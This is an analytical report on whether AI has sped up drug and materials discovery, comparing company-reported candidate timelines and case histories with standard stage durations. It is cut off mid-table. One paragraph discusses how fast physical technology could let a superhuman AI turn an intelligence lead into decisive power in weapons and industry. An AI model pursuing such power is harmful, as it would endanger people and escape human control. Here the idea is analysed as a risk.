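# How much AI has sped up drug and materials discovery, and what that says about claims of compressed progress

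## What compression claims say and how a speedup can be measured

Drug discovery is the search for substances that treat disease, and materials discovery is the search for useful new solids, such as alloys, catalysts and battery parts. Both are slow, and a new medicine takes 12 to 15 years on average, according to *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery*, a study by the health research foundation Wellcome and the consultancy BCG. During the 2020s, companies and universities brought artificial intelligence into this work through programs that design drug molecules, self-driving laboratories in which software chooses each experiment and machines carry it out, and very large collections of crystal structures that so far exist only as calculations.

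Some people who expect AI to surpass human researchers also make compression claims, which are forecasts that AI will fit many ordinary years of scientific progress into a few. The results in drug and materials discovery are relevant to these claims, but a list of fast projects is not enough to test them, because research has many stages, and a large gain at one stage may barely change the date on which a patient gets a drug or a factory gets a material.

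### Fifty to a hundred years in five to ten

The best-known compression claim comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Its central prediction is that powerful AI could give humanity "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". That is a tenfold compression if 50 years of progress takes 5 years and 100 years takes 10, but the ranges allow anything from fivefold (50 years in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5).

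Amodei's forecast period starts when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks, direct laboratory equipment, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would do all of a biologist's job, including choosing questions and designing new methods. Amodei thinks the most common misunderstanding of the forecast is that AI would only be a tool for analysing data.

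The case for a tenfold speedup rests on a few discoveries. Amodei estimates that about one major tool or technique a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or cheap genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that more talent could multiply the rate of these discoveries by ten or more. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes at will. Others began as small projects that few people thought promising, so lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

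This evidence is only suggestive. A list of breakthroughs leaves out the equally clever ideas that failed in the lab, so it cannot show how many failed experiments a faster thinker would still have had to run.

Amodei acknowledges large limits on how much intelligence can speed up research. Experiments on cells and animals can go only as fast as the biology allows. Animal experiments can take months and human ones years, and when each experiment depends on the last, the series may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. Sometimes the necessary data do not exist, as in particle physics, where theorists have more theories than accelerators can test. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws and ethics restrict experiments on people, and physical laws limit what is possible at all. Amodei forecasts a speedup of about tenfold rather than more because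 of these limits, though he expects AI to get around several of them in time, for example by developing cell cultures that replace some animal tests.

Amodei's essay treats clinical trials separately. He concedes that bureaucracy slows them, but attributes much of the delay to the drugs. Most have small or ambiguous effects, he argues, so companies need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators cleared the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. From this he estimates that a good drug could take about one year from start to finish, though critics dispute this estimate.

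MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at the think tank Forethought, make a broader version of the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would more likely than not bring a century of technological progress within a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort, once it equals human effort, would grow about fivefold a year even in their conservative scenario. They allow for diminishing returns, since discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers who work in parallel get in one another's way. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise this requirement to 10,000-fold because physical experiments and equipment would slow progress, but research effort would still grow ten-million-fold in the conservative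 scenario.

The argument is weakest in its allowance for experiments. The extra factor of ten is simply assumed, and it implies that more thinking can make up for slow experiments. More thinking can help researchers choose better experiments, but it can't shorten a stage that has to last three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields and that the slowest field does not hold back the rest. They expect smaller gains in drug development than in mathematics or computer science, and they say a century's worth of progress could arrive in a decade even if medicine made no progress. Their claim is therefore broader than Amodei's, and disappointing laboratory results would count much less against it.

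But how fast physical technology advances matters a great deal to arguments about how powerful superhuman AI could become. The dangers that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe include new bioweapons, drone swarms and a lasting advantage for whoever gets ahead first, and these depend on things that someone has to build and test. If drugs, materials and devices still take years of experiments, a system that out-thinks everyone would gain physical power slowly, and others would have time to respond. If those years shrink to months, a modest lead in intelligence could become a decisive one in weapons and industry.

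### From target to approved drug

Drug development begins with a target, usually a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. Biologists may spend many years gathering evidence for a target, and the standard timelines start only after a company has chosen one. Chemists then screen large numbers of molecules for hits, which are molecules with any effect on the target. They check which hits have acceptable basic properties, keep the best as leads, and then alter the leads step by step to improve properties such as absorption and solubility. This work ends in candidate nomination, when the company picks one molecule for the safety studies that regulators require before human testing.

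Those studies, mostly in animals, make up the preclinical stage. If they go well, the company files an investigational new drug application (IND), a request to begin testing in people. First human dosing is the day the first trial participant receives the drug. The trials have three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, usually in 100 or fewer healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for early signs of benefit in perhaps 100 to 500 patients. Phase III, usually with thousands of patients, measures whether the benefit is real and outweighs the harm. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* gives these trial sizes. The company then submits everything to the regulator and, if the drug is approved, launches it.

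The usual source for the length of each stage is a model that Paul and colleagues published in 2010, using data from 13 large drug companies and internal data from Eli Lilly. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020), in *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D*, a review of the literature on the subject, give its assumptions in months:

| Stage | Main work | Months | Share of total time | Projects that pass |
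|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-to-hit | Screening for molecules that act on the target | 12 | 7% | 80% |
| Hit-to-lead | Confirming and short-listing hits | 18 | 11% | 75% |
| Lead optimisation | Improving leads, up to candidate nomination | 24 | 15% | 85% |
| Preclinical | Safety studies, up to the IND | 12 | 7% | 69% |
| Phase I | Safety in people | 18 | 11% | 54% |
| Phase II | Early signs of benefit | 30 | 19% | 34% |
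| Phase III | Benefit in large groups | 30 | 19% | 70% |
| Submission to launch | Regulatory review and market entry | 18 | 11% | 91% |
| Whole path | | 162 | 100% | 4% |

The stages before human trials add up to 5.5 years and the later ones to 8, for a total of 13.5. Candidate nomination comes 4.5 years in, a third of the way through.

Other estimates of the total agree fairly well. The Pharmaceutical Benchmarking Forum's *Annual R&D General Metrics Study* (2012) found 13.7 years among leading companies. Estimates for individual stages vary more. In the studies that Kimmitt and Vieira collected, typical lengths for Phase I range from 5 to 33 months, depending on which projects the researchers counted and how they dated the start and end.

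Human testing also seems to have grown longer since Paul and colleagues built their model. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016), in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, report an average clinical development time of 6.4 years for drugs approved between 2005 and 2009, and a median of 9.1 years for projects under way between 2008 and 2012. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* puts the time from Phase I to approval at about 10.5 years, based on data from 2011 to 2020. If the stages before human trials still take the older estimate of 5.5 years, their share of the total falls from 41% to 34%. The baseline, meaning the duration or method an AI-assisted result is compared with, therefore needs a date as well as a source.

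### From predicted crystal to usable material

A new material goes through similar stages, though no regulator defines them. The first is prediction, in which a program calculates the energy of a proposed arrangement of atoms and compares it with the energies of other compounds of the same elements. If no combination of those compounds has lower energy, the crystal should not break down into them, and researchers can add it to a computed materials database, a collection of crystal structures that are predicted to be stable, most of which nobody has made. The calculation typically describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero and doesn't show how to make it.

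To synthesise a material, a chemist or a self-driving laboratory has to choose starting powders, a temperature and a heating time that yield the intended compound rather than a similar one that forms more easily. The next step is to identify what the furnace produced. Laboratories usually use powder X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystalline powder from the pattern in which it scatters X-rays. Different crystals can produce similar patterns, so the results need careful interpretation. Identification is especially difficult when a crystal has compositional disorder, meaning that different elements randomly occupy the same set of positions, although the prediction gave each element its own.

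A correctly identified powder may still be useless. Property testing determines, for example, whether a battery material conducts ions well enough and survives repeated charging. Durability tests can take months even when engineers use heat to speed up the wear. Scale-up means going from grams to tonnes at a tolerable price, with the same purity in every batch, and then persuading a manufacturer to design a product around the material.

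Amodei counts materials science among the activities limited by the speed of the outside world, while MacAskill and Moorhouse count it among those where good simulations could often replace physical experiments. Both may be right about different stages. Simulation can replace much of the search for candidates and some of the property testing, but it doesn't make a factory faster to build. Materials science also lacks medicine's fixed checkpoints, which makes it easier to make vague claims about progress. When a company says it "discovered" a material in a week, it may have a calculation, a few milligrams of powder or a product it can sell.

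### The arithmetic of a partial speedup

Two ratios keep such statements apart. A stage speedup is the old duration of one stage of research divided by its new duration. The overall speedup is the old duration of the whole path, from idea to working product, divided by the new one. If f stands for each stage's share of the original time and s for its stage speedup, then:

**overall speedup = 1 ÷ (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + … + fₙ/sₙ)**

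Each term is the time a stage now takes, as a fraction of the original total time. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when they improve only part of it.

As other stages get faster, a stage that nobody has sped up soon takes up most of the total time, even if it was short at first. Suppose a hypothetical product takes ten years, four for design and six for testing, and AI makes design four times faster but doesn't change testing. The overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.4/4 + 0.6/1), which is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, and the ten years become seven. Even instant design would only reduce the total to six years, a speedup of about 1.7. For a tenfold speedup, testing would have to finish within a year even if design took no time.

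The formula assumes that the stages run one after another, but real stages overlap. In figures from DiMasi and colleagues (2016) that Kimmitt and Vieira report, the average lengths of the three trial phases add up to 116 months, yet the expected time from the start of trials to submission was only about 81 months. A sound calculation has to measure each stage's share of the total time from the start of that stage to the start of the next, or it will overstate how much time AI saves by counting cuts to overlapping months.

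### Latency, throughput, success and quality

An overall speedup describes latency, the time one project takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of projects finished per year. A company that runs ten projects at a time, each lasting ten years, finishes one a year on average. With enough staff and money to run a hundred at a time, it would finish ten a year, but each would still take ten years.

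Amodei relies on this difference. A thousand years of progress in ten and a hundred years in one are both hundredfold compressions, but he is open to a thousand years in five to ten and very sceptical about a hundred in one. His reason is that each experiment takes a certain amount of time, and researchers must repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. Parallel work gets more done in each round of experiments but does not remove the need for successive rounds.

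If developing a drug takes 13.5 years, a project that starts on the day powerful AI arrives will end after Amodei's window of five to ten years, even if a million others run in parallel. If it takes one year, researchers could test a drug, learn from the patients and try again several times within that window. Much of the medical forecast depends on that one-year estimate, and comparatively little on how fast AI can design molecules.

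Success rate is a separate measure from speed. Multiplying the pass rates in the table shows that about 4% of projects reach the market, or roughly one in 24. If AI doubled the Phase II pass rate from 34% to 68% and changed nothing else, approvals per project started would double without any stage getting shorter. A modelling study by Wellcome estimated that AI could save at least 25 to 50% of time and cost up to the end of the preclinical stage, but still concluded that better odds in the clinic would have the biggest impact. Kimmitt and Vieira cite an analysis of drugs that failed in Phases II and III between 2013 and 2015, in which 52% failed because they did not work well enough. Finding a molecule sooner helps little if its target turns out not to matter in people. Skipping checks can even make the early stages faster but lower the success rate later.

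Quality also matters, and a count of products does not measure it. Ten drugs that resemble existing ones add less than a single cure. Amodei's list of what a compressed century might hold is mostly about quality: eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease, and doubling the human lifespan. Higher quality can also reduce latency, since a smaller trial can show that a drug works if its effect is large. This is the most plausible way for better design to shorten the stages it does not directly affect, and it would appear first as stronger Phase II results. For materials, the corresponding questions are what share of predicted compounds anyone manages to make and whether those compounds outperform what factories already use.

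### What would count for and against

Good evidence for a compression claim would be a group of AI-designed drugs, chosen before their outcomes were known, that went from target to approval in a fraction of the time comparable drugs took in the same years. They would also need to succeed at least as often and benefit patients at least as much. For materials, good evidence would be predicted compounds regularly being used in products within a year or two of the prediction. Partial improvements in the slow stages would also support the claim, such as a higher pass rate in Phase II or trials that needed fewer patients because the drugs worked better.

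Savings limited to the early stages would count against claims of compressed progress if human trials still lasted as long and failed as often as before. A database full of compounds that nobody can make, or that chemists had already made under another description, would also count against them. A short list of record-breaking projects is weak evidence either way, because some projects were always much faster than the average.

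None of these disappointments would refute Amodei outright, because his forecast concerns AI that does a scientist's whole job, and most of the tools in the 2020s evidence did narrower work. But they can help explain why each stage is slow. Chemists lose time when they guess badly which molecule to make, and AI that guesses better should save more of that time every year. If doctors must wait two years to see whether a tumour returns, better guesses save no time until somebody finds an earlier measurement that reliably predicts the outcome, and proving it reliable takes further trials.

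MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim is harder to test on drugs and materials because it concerns an average over all fields, which could reach a century of progress in a decade through mathematics and software alone. But such a decade would do little to support the argument about physical power. That argument concerns things like weapons and factories, so the pace of the slow experimental fields matters most.

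## What companies report about the time needed to find a drug candidate

Companies that design drugs with AI were the first to report that it sped up drug research. Most of their figures cover the work up to the nomination of a drug candidate. In the model of Paul and colleagues, that work takes 54 months (12 from target to hit and 42 from hit to candidate). But companies measure from different starting points, and a difference of a few months is large when the whole reported time is about a year.

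### Exscientia's twelve months and eight months

On 30 January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, announced a Phase I trial of DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that they had created using AI. They said the "exploratory research phase" had taken less than 12 months, against a "typical average of 4.5 years", but did not define the phase (University of Dundee, *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate Begins Clinical Study*, 2020). Since 4.5 years is exactly the model's figure for target to nomination, the 12 months probably also end at nomination and leave out the safety studies done between nomination and the trial.

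In April 2021 Exscientia announced a trial of a cancer drug, EXS-21546, which it had developed with the company Evotec. Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, said the team had found the molecule "within 8 months of project initiation". In November of the following year, Exscientia (2022) said the search had taken nine months and involved testing 163 compounds.

Exscientia's investor presentation *Better drugs, faster* (2022) suggests that the full search took longer than either figure. It charts seven projects under code names. The one with 163 compounds appears to have taken three months from target to hit and another eight from hit to candidate, or 11 in all. If so, the eight months exclude the search for a first hit and should be compared with 42 months, not 54. Another drug in the chart fits this reading. Exscientia said that it found EXS4318, the 150th compound made, within 11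 months "after initiating design". The chart's project with 150 compounds seems to have needed five months to find a hit before those 11 began. The seven projects averaged 13.7 months from target to candidate.

Some journalists stretched the claim further. pharmaphorum's *Exscientia starts trials of first AI-derived cancer immunotherapy* said the company took the drug from concept to "clinical trial-ready" in eight months. That would include the whole preclinical stage, which Hopkins had not claimed.

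### Insilico Medicine's 22 candidates

Insilico Medicine, a drug developer, released a much larger set of figures in early 2025, covering the 22 candidates it nominated between 2021 and 2024. An average over that many projects is better evidence than a single record. The candidates took about 13 months each on average, and chemists made about 70 molecules per project, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* (2025). *Insilico Medicine Reports Benchmarks for its AI-Designed Therapeutics* (Petrov, 2025) reports that the fastest project, a cancer drug developed with Fosun Pharma, took nine months and the slowest took 18.

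On another web page, Insilico Medicine describes the same years differently, reporting 20 candidates, an average time of 12 to 18 months, and 60 to 200 molecules made per project. The 13-month figure falls within that range, but the molecule counts are harder to reconcile. One of the 22 projects, a bowel-disease drug called ISM5411, made 115 molecules. If another made 200, the other 20 would have to average about 61 for the overall mean to be 70, which would put almost every project near the bottom of the stated range.

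The baseline varies even more. Petrov compares the 13 months with a traditional 2.5 to 4 years, and the company's web page compares its average with 3 to 6 years. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) uses 4.5 years. Thirteen months is therefore 2.3 to 5.5 times faster, depending on the baseline. The starting point is also different, with "project initiation" on the web page and "target discovery" in the interim results. Finding a new target can take years by itself, so these could be very different intervals.

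The company is clearer about where the interval ends. Before it nominates a molecule, it tests how tightly the molecule binds to the target, how the body absorbs and breaks it down, and whether it works in diseased animals. It also measures drug levels in mice, rats and dogs and runs 28-day toxicity studies in two species. The 13 months therefore include this testing as well as computer design.

Before filing an IND, the company still has to run toxicity studies that follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the quality rules that regulators require for formal safety data, because the earlier studies were "non-GLP". It also has to work out how to make the drug in larger, consistently pure batches. Paul and colleagues allow 12 months for this stage. Petrov also writes that one Insilico drug, ISM5939, went from design to IND clearance in three months, but this can't be right if the company's fastest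 project took nine months just to reach nomination.

Insilico also reported a 100% success rate in moving candidates into the studies needed for an IND, excluding any it dropped for "strategic" reasons. The rate counts candidates that began those studies, whether or not they later passed. A company may drop a drug because a competitor is ahead, money is short, or early results look mediocre, and outsiders usually can't tell which. If every abandoned candidate counts as a strategic decision, the rate will be 100% however many the company abandons. The number that received IND clearance is more informative. Ten of the 22 had it by early 2025, though 45% shouldn't be read as a success rate because the newest candidates had barely had time to reach that stage.

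### Recursion and Iambic

Recursion, an American company that combined with Exscientia in November 2024, reports slightly longer times. In its annual results, Recursion (2026) said that each of its advanced candidates had taken about 17 months and 330 compounds, against industry averages of 42 months and more than 2,500 compounds. The 42 months match the model's interval from hit to candidate. On an earnings call in August, however, the chief executive, Najat Khan, said the company had gone "from target to candidate" in about a year and a half, and compared that with four years (Recursion, 2026). If the 17 months do start at the target, the annual results understated Recursion's advantage, because the industry average they used appears to start later, at the hit.

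A company may also leave out the starting point when it later repeats the timeline for the same drug. In its annual results, Recursion reported that REC-7735, a cancer drug, took ten months "from first novel hit". On the August call, its chief medical officer said only that the platform had delivered a candidate in ten months.

Iambic (2025), a company in San Diego, reports that it took its cancer drug IAM1363 from the start of the project to the start of a clinical trial in two years. The same stages, including preclinical work, take 66 months in the model. Iambic's figure covers more of the work than the eight-month figure and ends with a public event, though it looks less impressive.

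The table compares each figure with the same interval in Paul and colleagues' model. This baseline is imperfect, but using it throughout removes differences caused by companies choosing their own.

| Company and project | Reported months | Interval | Months in the model | Stage speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exscientia, DSP-1181 | under 12 | Probably target to candidate | 54 | over 4.5 |
| Exscientia, EXS-21546 | 8 | Apparently hit to candidate | 42 | 5.3 |
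| Exscientia, average of seven | 13.7 | Target to candidate | 54 | 3.9 |
| Insilico, average of 22 | 13 | Project start to candidate | 54 | 4.2 |
| Recursion, average | 17 | Target to candidate | 54 | 3.2 |
| Recursion, REC-7735 | 10 | First novel hit to candidate | 42 | 4.2 |
| Iambic, IAM1363 | 24 | Project start to first trial | 66 | 2.8 |

The averages over several projects range from about three to four, and the highest figure comes from a single project. The rows are not fully independent, because Recursion inherited Exscientia's drugs and design software.

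### How design software shortens the search

Chemists improve a molecule in rounds. They design a batch of variants, make and test them, and use the results to design the next batch. The time from hit to candidate is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each, and AI companies try to reduce both.

The companies begin with generative models, which propose new molecules that should fit the target. Recursion generates more than 100 million a year and steers its models towards molecules that chemists can make. Other models then predict each molecule's properties, such as how strongly it binds to the target, whether it also binds to similar proteins, how quickly the liver breaks it down, and whether it might disturb the heartbeat. These predictions let chemists discard most of the proposals without making them.

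A good drug has to meet all these requirements at once, and a change that improves one property often spoils another. For example, when Exscientia looked for a drug against CDK7, a protein that helps cancer cells divide, it wanted a molecule that would halve the protein's activity at a concentration below 10 nanomolar. It also wanted cells like those lining the gut to pump the molecule out no more than five times as readily as they let it in. A competitor's drug already in trials met the first requirement, at 6 nanomolar, but failed the second, with a ratio of 51. Exscientia's candidate met both, at 2 nanomolar and a ratio of 4, after chemists had made 136 compounds.

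Exscientia then chooses a few molecules to make. At first, the models have little data on the new target and their predictions are often wrong, so choosing the molecules with the best predicted scores works poorly. The company therefore uses active learning, in which software picks the compounds whose test results would improve the models most, even if some look unpromising to a chemist. Once the predictions improve, the team switches to compounds that are likely to meet the requirements. Each round should then achieve more than if chemists relied on intuition, and the project should need fewer rounds.

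Automated laboratories can also shorten each round. Iambic says it completes one every week. The financial news site MarketBeat reported that Recursion went through 242 compounds in 13 rounds over ten months for REC-7735. That averages about 19 compounds and a little over three weeks per round.

The time needed to find a candidate has fallen much less than the number of molecules made. Exscientia's seven projects averaged 281 compounds, about a ninth of the industry figure of 2,500 that the company cites, but the time from hit to candidate fell only by a factor of 3.8. Insilico averaged 70 compounds, about 36 times fewer than 2,500, and its projects were about four times faster. Time probably fell less because chemists make and test the compounds in a batch at the same time. Leaving one out saves money but hardly any time, unless a whole round disappears or gets shorter. Prediction also can't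 shorten the animal studies near the end of the search, such as a 28-day toxicity study.

Insilico's more recent results suggest the same limit. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported a total of 28 candidates by March 2026, and the total reached 33 by August. Nine of the 33 came in the first seven and a half months of 2026, compared with 22 in the four years to 2024. The number of candidates found per year has therefore more than doubled, but the time needed to find each one has not visibly changed. The company still gives an average of 12 to 18 months, and a recent obesity drug, ISM0676, took 14. AI models improved enormously over the same period, so if better design were all that mattered, the time per candidate should have fallen.

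### What an announcement can establish

Outsiders can often check when an interval ended, because a regulator's clearance or the start of a trial shows that the molecule had reached a certain stage by that date. Only the company knows when the project began, and it can choose the starting point after seeing how long the work took. Exscientia warned investors in its presentation that no independent source had verified its internal research or its definitions. But several companies have now reported dozens of candidates, with typical times between one year and a year and a half. It would be hard to explain so many by luck or convenient start dates, so the claim that teams using AI can repeatedly nominate candidates this quickly is credible.

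How long a new project will take is less clear, because the averages include only projects that produced a candidate. In Paul and colleagues' model, about half of all projects fail before that point. The averages also leave out slow projects that are still running. When Exscientia published its chart of seven, it had more than 30 projects in progress, and any that were taking three years could not yet have appeared in the average.

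The announcements also don't show how much of the saving came from AI, because none of the companies ran the same project with a conventional team. Sumitomo had long experience with the family of proteins that DSP-1181 acts on, and the partners credited that experience as well as the software. Insilico runs several steps in parallel, which would save time with any design method. Many of the targets were also familiar. HER2, the target of Iambic's drug, has been known for decades, and the 54-month average may not reflect the head start a chemist gets from a well-studied protein and many published molecules.

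How quickly a drug candidate is found is also a poor guide to whether it is any good. Sumitomo later chose not to continue with DSP-1181, according to *Exscientia*, an article from UKRI, the British public research funder.

Even if Insilico's 13-month figure is accurate and the time saved is entirely due to AI, the model's full path would shorten from 162 months to 121, an overall speedup of about 1.3 times. A drug program starting from a target today would still take about ten years to reach patients.

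## Three case histories from target to patients

The histories of individual drugs show what happens to the time saved in early research once a company has nominated its candidate. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, its treatment for a lung disease. The drug has reached Phase III. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is closer to approval. The American company Nimbus designed it with simulation software from Schrödinger, then sold it to the Japanese company Takeda. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to build on the protein-prediction program AlphaFold, has some of the best-known AI in the field, but in mid-November 2026 it was still preparing for its first trial.

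### How Insilico found rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs for unknown reasons, and half of untreated patients die within two or three years. Insilico began looking for a new target in 2019 with a program named PandaOmics. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program combined data on patients' lung tissue with maps of interacting proteins and text from papers, clinical trials and grant applications, and scored genes by several methods. Filters then kept only kinases, a class of signalling enzymes, and favoured those new to the field that a small molecule could probably reach. TNIK, a kinase that other researchers had studied in cancer, ranked first.

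Ren and colleagues also checked the method by training the models on data published before a cut-off date and testing whether the models could predict which targets drug companies took up afterwards. This tests whether software can anticipate the industry's interests, but only trials in patients can show whether the targets matter.

The computer search for a hypothesis and a target took about a week, according to Fierce Biotech's *Breaking Big Pharma's AI barrier*, and the software suggested 20 targets, from which the team chose one. A second program, Chemistry42, then ran 30 generative models in parallel to design molecules for the pocket where TNIK binds its fuel, ATP. The early molecules bound TNIK strongly, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved, so the chemists had to improve them. Insilico made fewer than 80 molecules in all. It also tested the drug on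 mice with scarred lungs, in experiments that took about three weeks and that faster software would not have shortened.

Insilico gives about 18 months for this work, but its dates don't quite agree. Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* dates the candidate's nomination to February 2021, 18 months after the company first identified TNIK, which implies a start in August 2019. Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) dates the nomination to December 2020 and its announcement to February 2021. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, has since said that the company identified the target "at the end of 2019", according to Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

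Discovery therefore took 18 months by the broadest definition and about 12 by the narrowest. Paul and colleagues' model allows 54 months from target to nomination, so this stage was 3 to 4.5 times faster. The 18-month figure is in a way more impressive, because it includes the search for a target, which the model leaves out.

### Rentosertib after nomination

Eight healthy volunteers in Australia were the first people to receive the drug, in November 2021. They took part in a microdose study, which measures how the body handles a dose far too small to treat anyone. Phase I began in New Zealand in February 2022 with 78 healthy volunteers, and those on repeated doses took the drug for seven days. Insilico ran another Phase I trial in China.

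In April 2023 the company began enrolling patients in a Phase IIa trial, a small, early form of Phase II. The 71 patients, all in China, took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and those on the highest daily dose gained lung capacity on average. The last follow-up visit was in August 2024, and Phase III opened two years later. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase III trial in July 2026, with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first patient's dose in September.

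The table uses August 2019 as the start date and February 2021 as the nomination date. The last two rows are the company's forecast, as reported by Proffitt. The article gives September 2025 for the first Phase III patient, apparently a misprint for 2026. Percentages may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Interval | Dates | Months | Share of time to Phase III | Share of time to approval |
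|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target search to candidate nomination | Aug 2019 – Feb 2021 | 18 | 21% | 14% |
| Nomination to first human dosing | Feb 2021 – Nov 2021 | 9 | 11% | 7% |
| First human dosing to Phase I | Nov 2021 – Feb 2022 | 3 | 4% | 2% |
| Start of Phase I to start of Phase IIa | Feb 2022 – Apr 2023 | 14 | 16% | 11% |
| Phase IIa | Apr 2023 – Aug 2024 | 16 | 19% | 12% |
| End of Phase IIa to first Phase III patient | Aug 2024 – Sep 2026 | 25 | 29% | 19% |
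| Phase III, to first results (forecast) | Sep 2026 – Dec 2029 | 39 | | 29% |
| Results to approval (forecast) | Dec 2029 – Sep 2030 | 9 | | 7% |
| Total | | 133 | 85 months | 133 months |

Insilico's discovery work took 18 of the 85 months between the start of the project and the first Phase III patient, or 21%. With the narrowest dates for discovery, December 2019 to December 2020, the share falls to 15%. In the model, discovery takes 47% of the time to Phase III. If discovery had taken Insilico one day, Phase III would still have started more than five and a half years into the project.

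Rentosertib's speedup so far is about 1.3, measured against the model's 114 months to the start of Phase III. If the forecast holds, the speedup for the whole path will be 1.2, with approval after 11 years. All of that gain comes from the stages before nomination, where Insilico saved 36 months. Zhavoronkov told reporters at the July briefing that after nomination "you're moving with the speed of traffic", and rentosertib is on course to take 115 months from nomination to approval, compared with 108 in the model.

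The longest interval before Phase III was the 25 months between the end of one trial and the start of the next. During this time Insilico published its results, in June 2025, and prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. It had also planned to discuss with regulators a Phase IIb trial, which would have tested the drug in more people for longer. It then skipped that trial in China and went straight to Phase III, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This probably saved a year or more, but AI had no obvious role in it, and the company has entered its largest trial with only 12 weeks of evidence from 71 patients.

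Most of the time in the trials is spent finding patients. Phase IIa lasted 16 months even though each patient needed only 12 weeks of treatment. For Phase III, Insilico expects to spend 26 months enrolling 320 patients, then 13 more treating the last of them and producing initial results. It plans to use about 50 hospitals, so each would enroll about one patient every four months. The disease is rare, with about seven new cases a year per 100,000 people in the United States, so each hospital has few patients to enroll.

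Biology may strictly require only a fraction of this time. The longest courses of treatment in the successive trials (a week, 12 weeks and 52 weeks) add up to 15 months, while the forecast period from first human dosing to approval is 106 months, seven times as long. In principle, more hospitals, faster decisions and overlapping trials could close much of this gap, which gives some support to Amodei's view that trials need not take so long. Better molecule design could help mainly by allowing smaller trials, but rentosertib's Phase III is already small.

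### What the cost figures cover

Reported costs of finding rentosertib range from $150,000 to about $40 million, and several of the figures appear to cover different work. Insilico Medicine's 2021 announcement gives the clearest breakdown, with about $1.8 million spent on lung fibrosis and $800,000 on other fibrotic diseases, from the first hypothesis to the choice of a candidate. BioCentury's *Insilico’s IPF candidate links, and tests, AI-led target and compound discovery* (2021) uses only the $1.8 million. Insilico's 2022 account gives $2.6 million, which is the sum of the two amounts.

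Neither figure includes the later safety studies or any trial. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*, a review article, applies the $2.6 million to the whole 30 months before human testing, but Insilico's own account applies it to the first 18 months and lists the next 12 separately.

Mansour and Sukkarieh give the lowest figure in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* (2026), an "out-of-pocket" cost of about $150,000 up to nomination. They warn that it rests on the industry's own reporting. The figure seems too low to cover everything. Even if Insilico had spent all of it on making its nearly 80 molecules, it would have had less than $2,000 for each and nothing left for mouse studies. The figure may cover only the computing or have come from another project.

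At the high end, *Quicker Cures*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, puts the cost at a tenth of the more than $400 million that traditional methods would have needed. That tenth, roughly $40 million, is about 15 times Insilico's own total. The $1.8 million is the best-supported figure for the lung drug, though it probably excludes the cost of the software Insilico had been building since 2014.

### Zasocitinib's long search

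Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, a kinase that helps immune cells respond to inflammatory signals. The fullest account of its early years is LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), a blog post by an investor who co-founded Nimbus and became its chairman. A Nimbus team chose TYK2 in the autumn of 2011, based on new findings in human genetics. Late that year, the company ran its first virtual screen with Schrödinger. In a virtual screen, software tests a large library of molecules against a model of the protein to predict which will bind.

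For the next few years the chemists targeted the catalytic site, the pocket where TYK2 carries out its chemical reaction. Three related kinases, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, have very similar pockets, and blocking those raised safety concerns. Despite heavy use of computer simulation, the team found molecules that were only modestly selective for TYK2. It eventually switched to another part of the protein, the pseudokinase domain, which differs enough between the four kinases for a drug to target TYK2 selectively. A molecule that binds there changes how the protein behaves without directly blocking the catalytic site.

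That change led to zasocitinib. Nimbus filed the IND in November 2019 and, after COVID-19 delays, had results from a 28-day trial in patients by the spring of 2021. Phase IIb began in August 2021, and Nimbus announced the main results in November 2022. The next month, Takeda agreed to buy the program for up to $6 billion, and it then took the drug through Phase III. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide on approval by mid-March 2027.

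In the table, October stands for the autumn of 2011.

| Interval | Dates | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target to IND | Oct 2011 – Nov 2019 | 97 | 52% |
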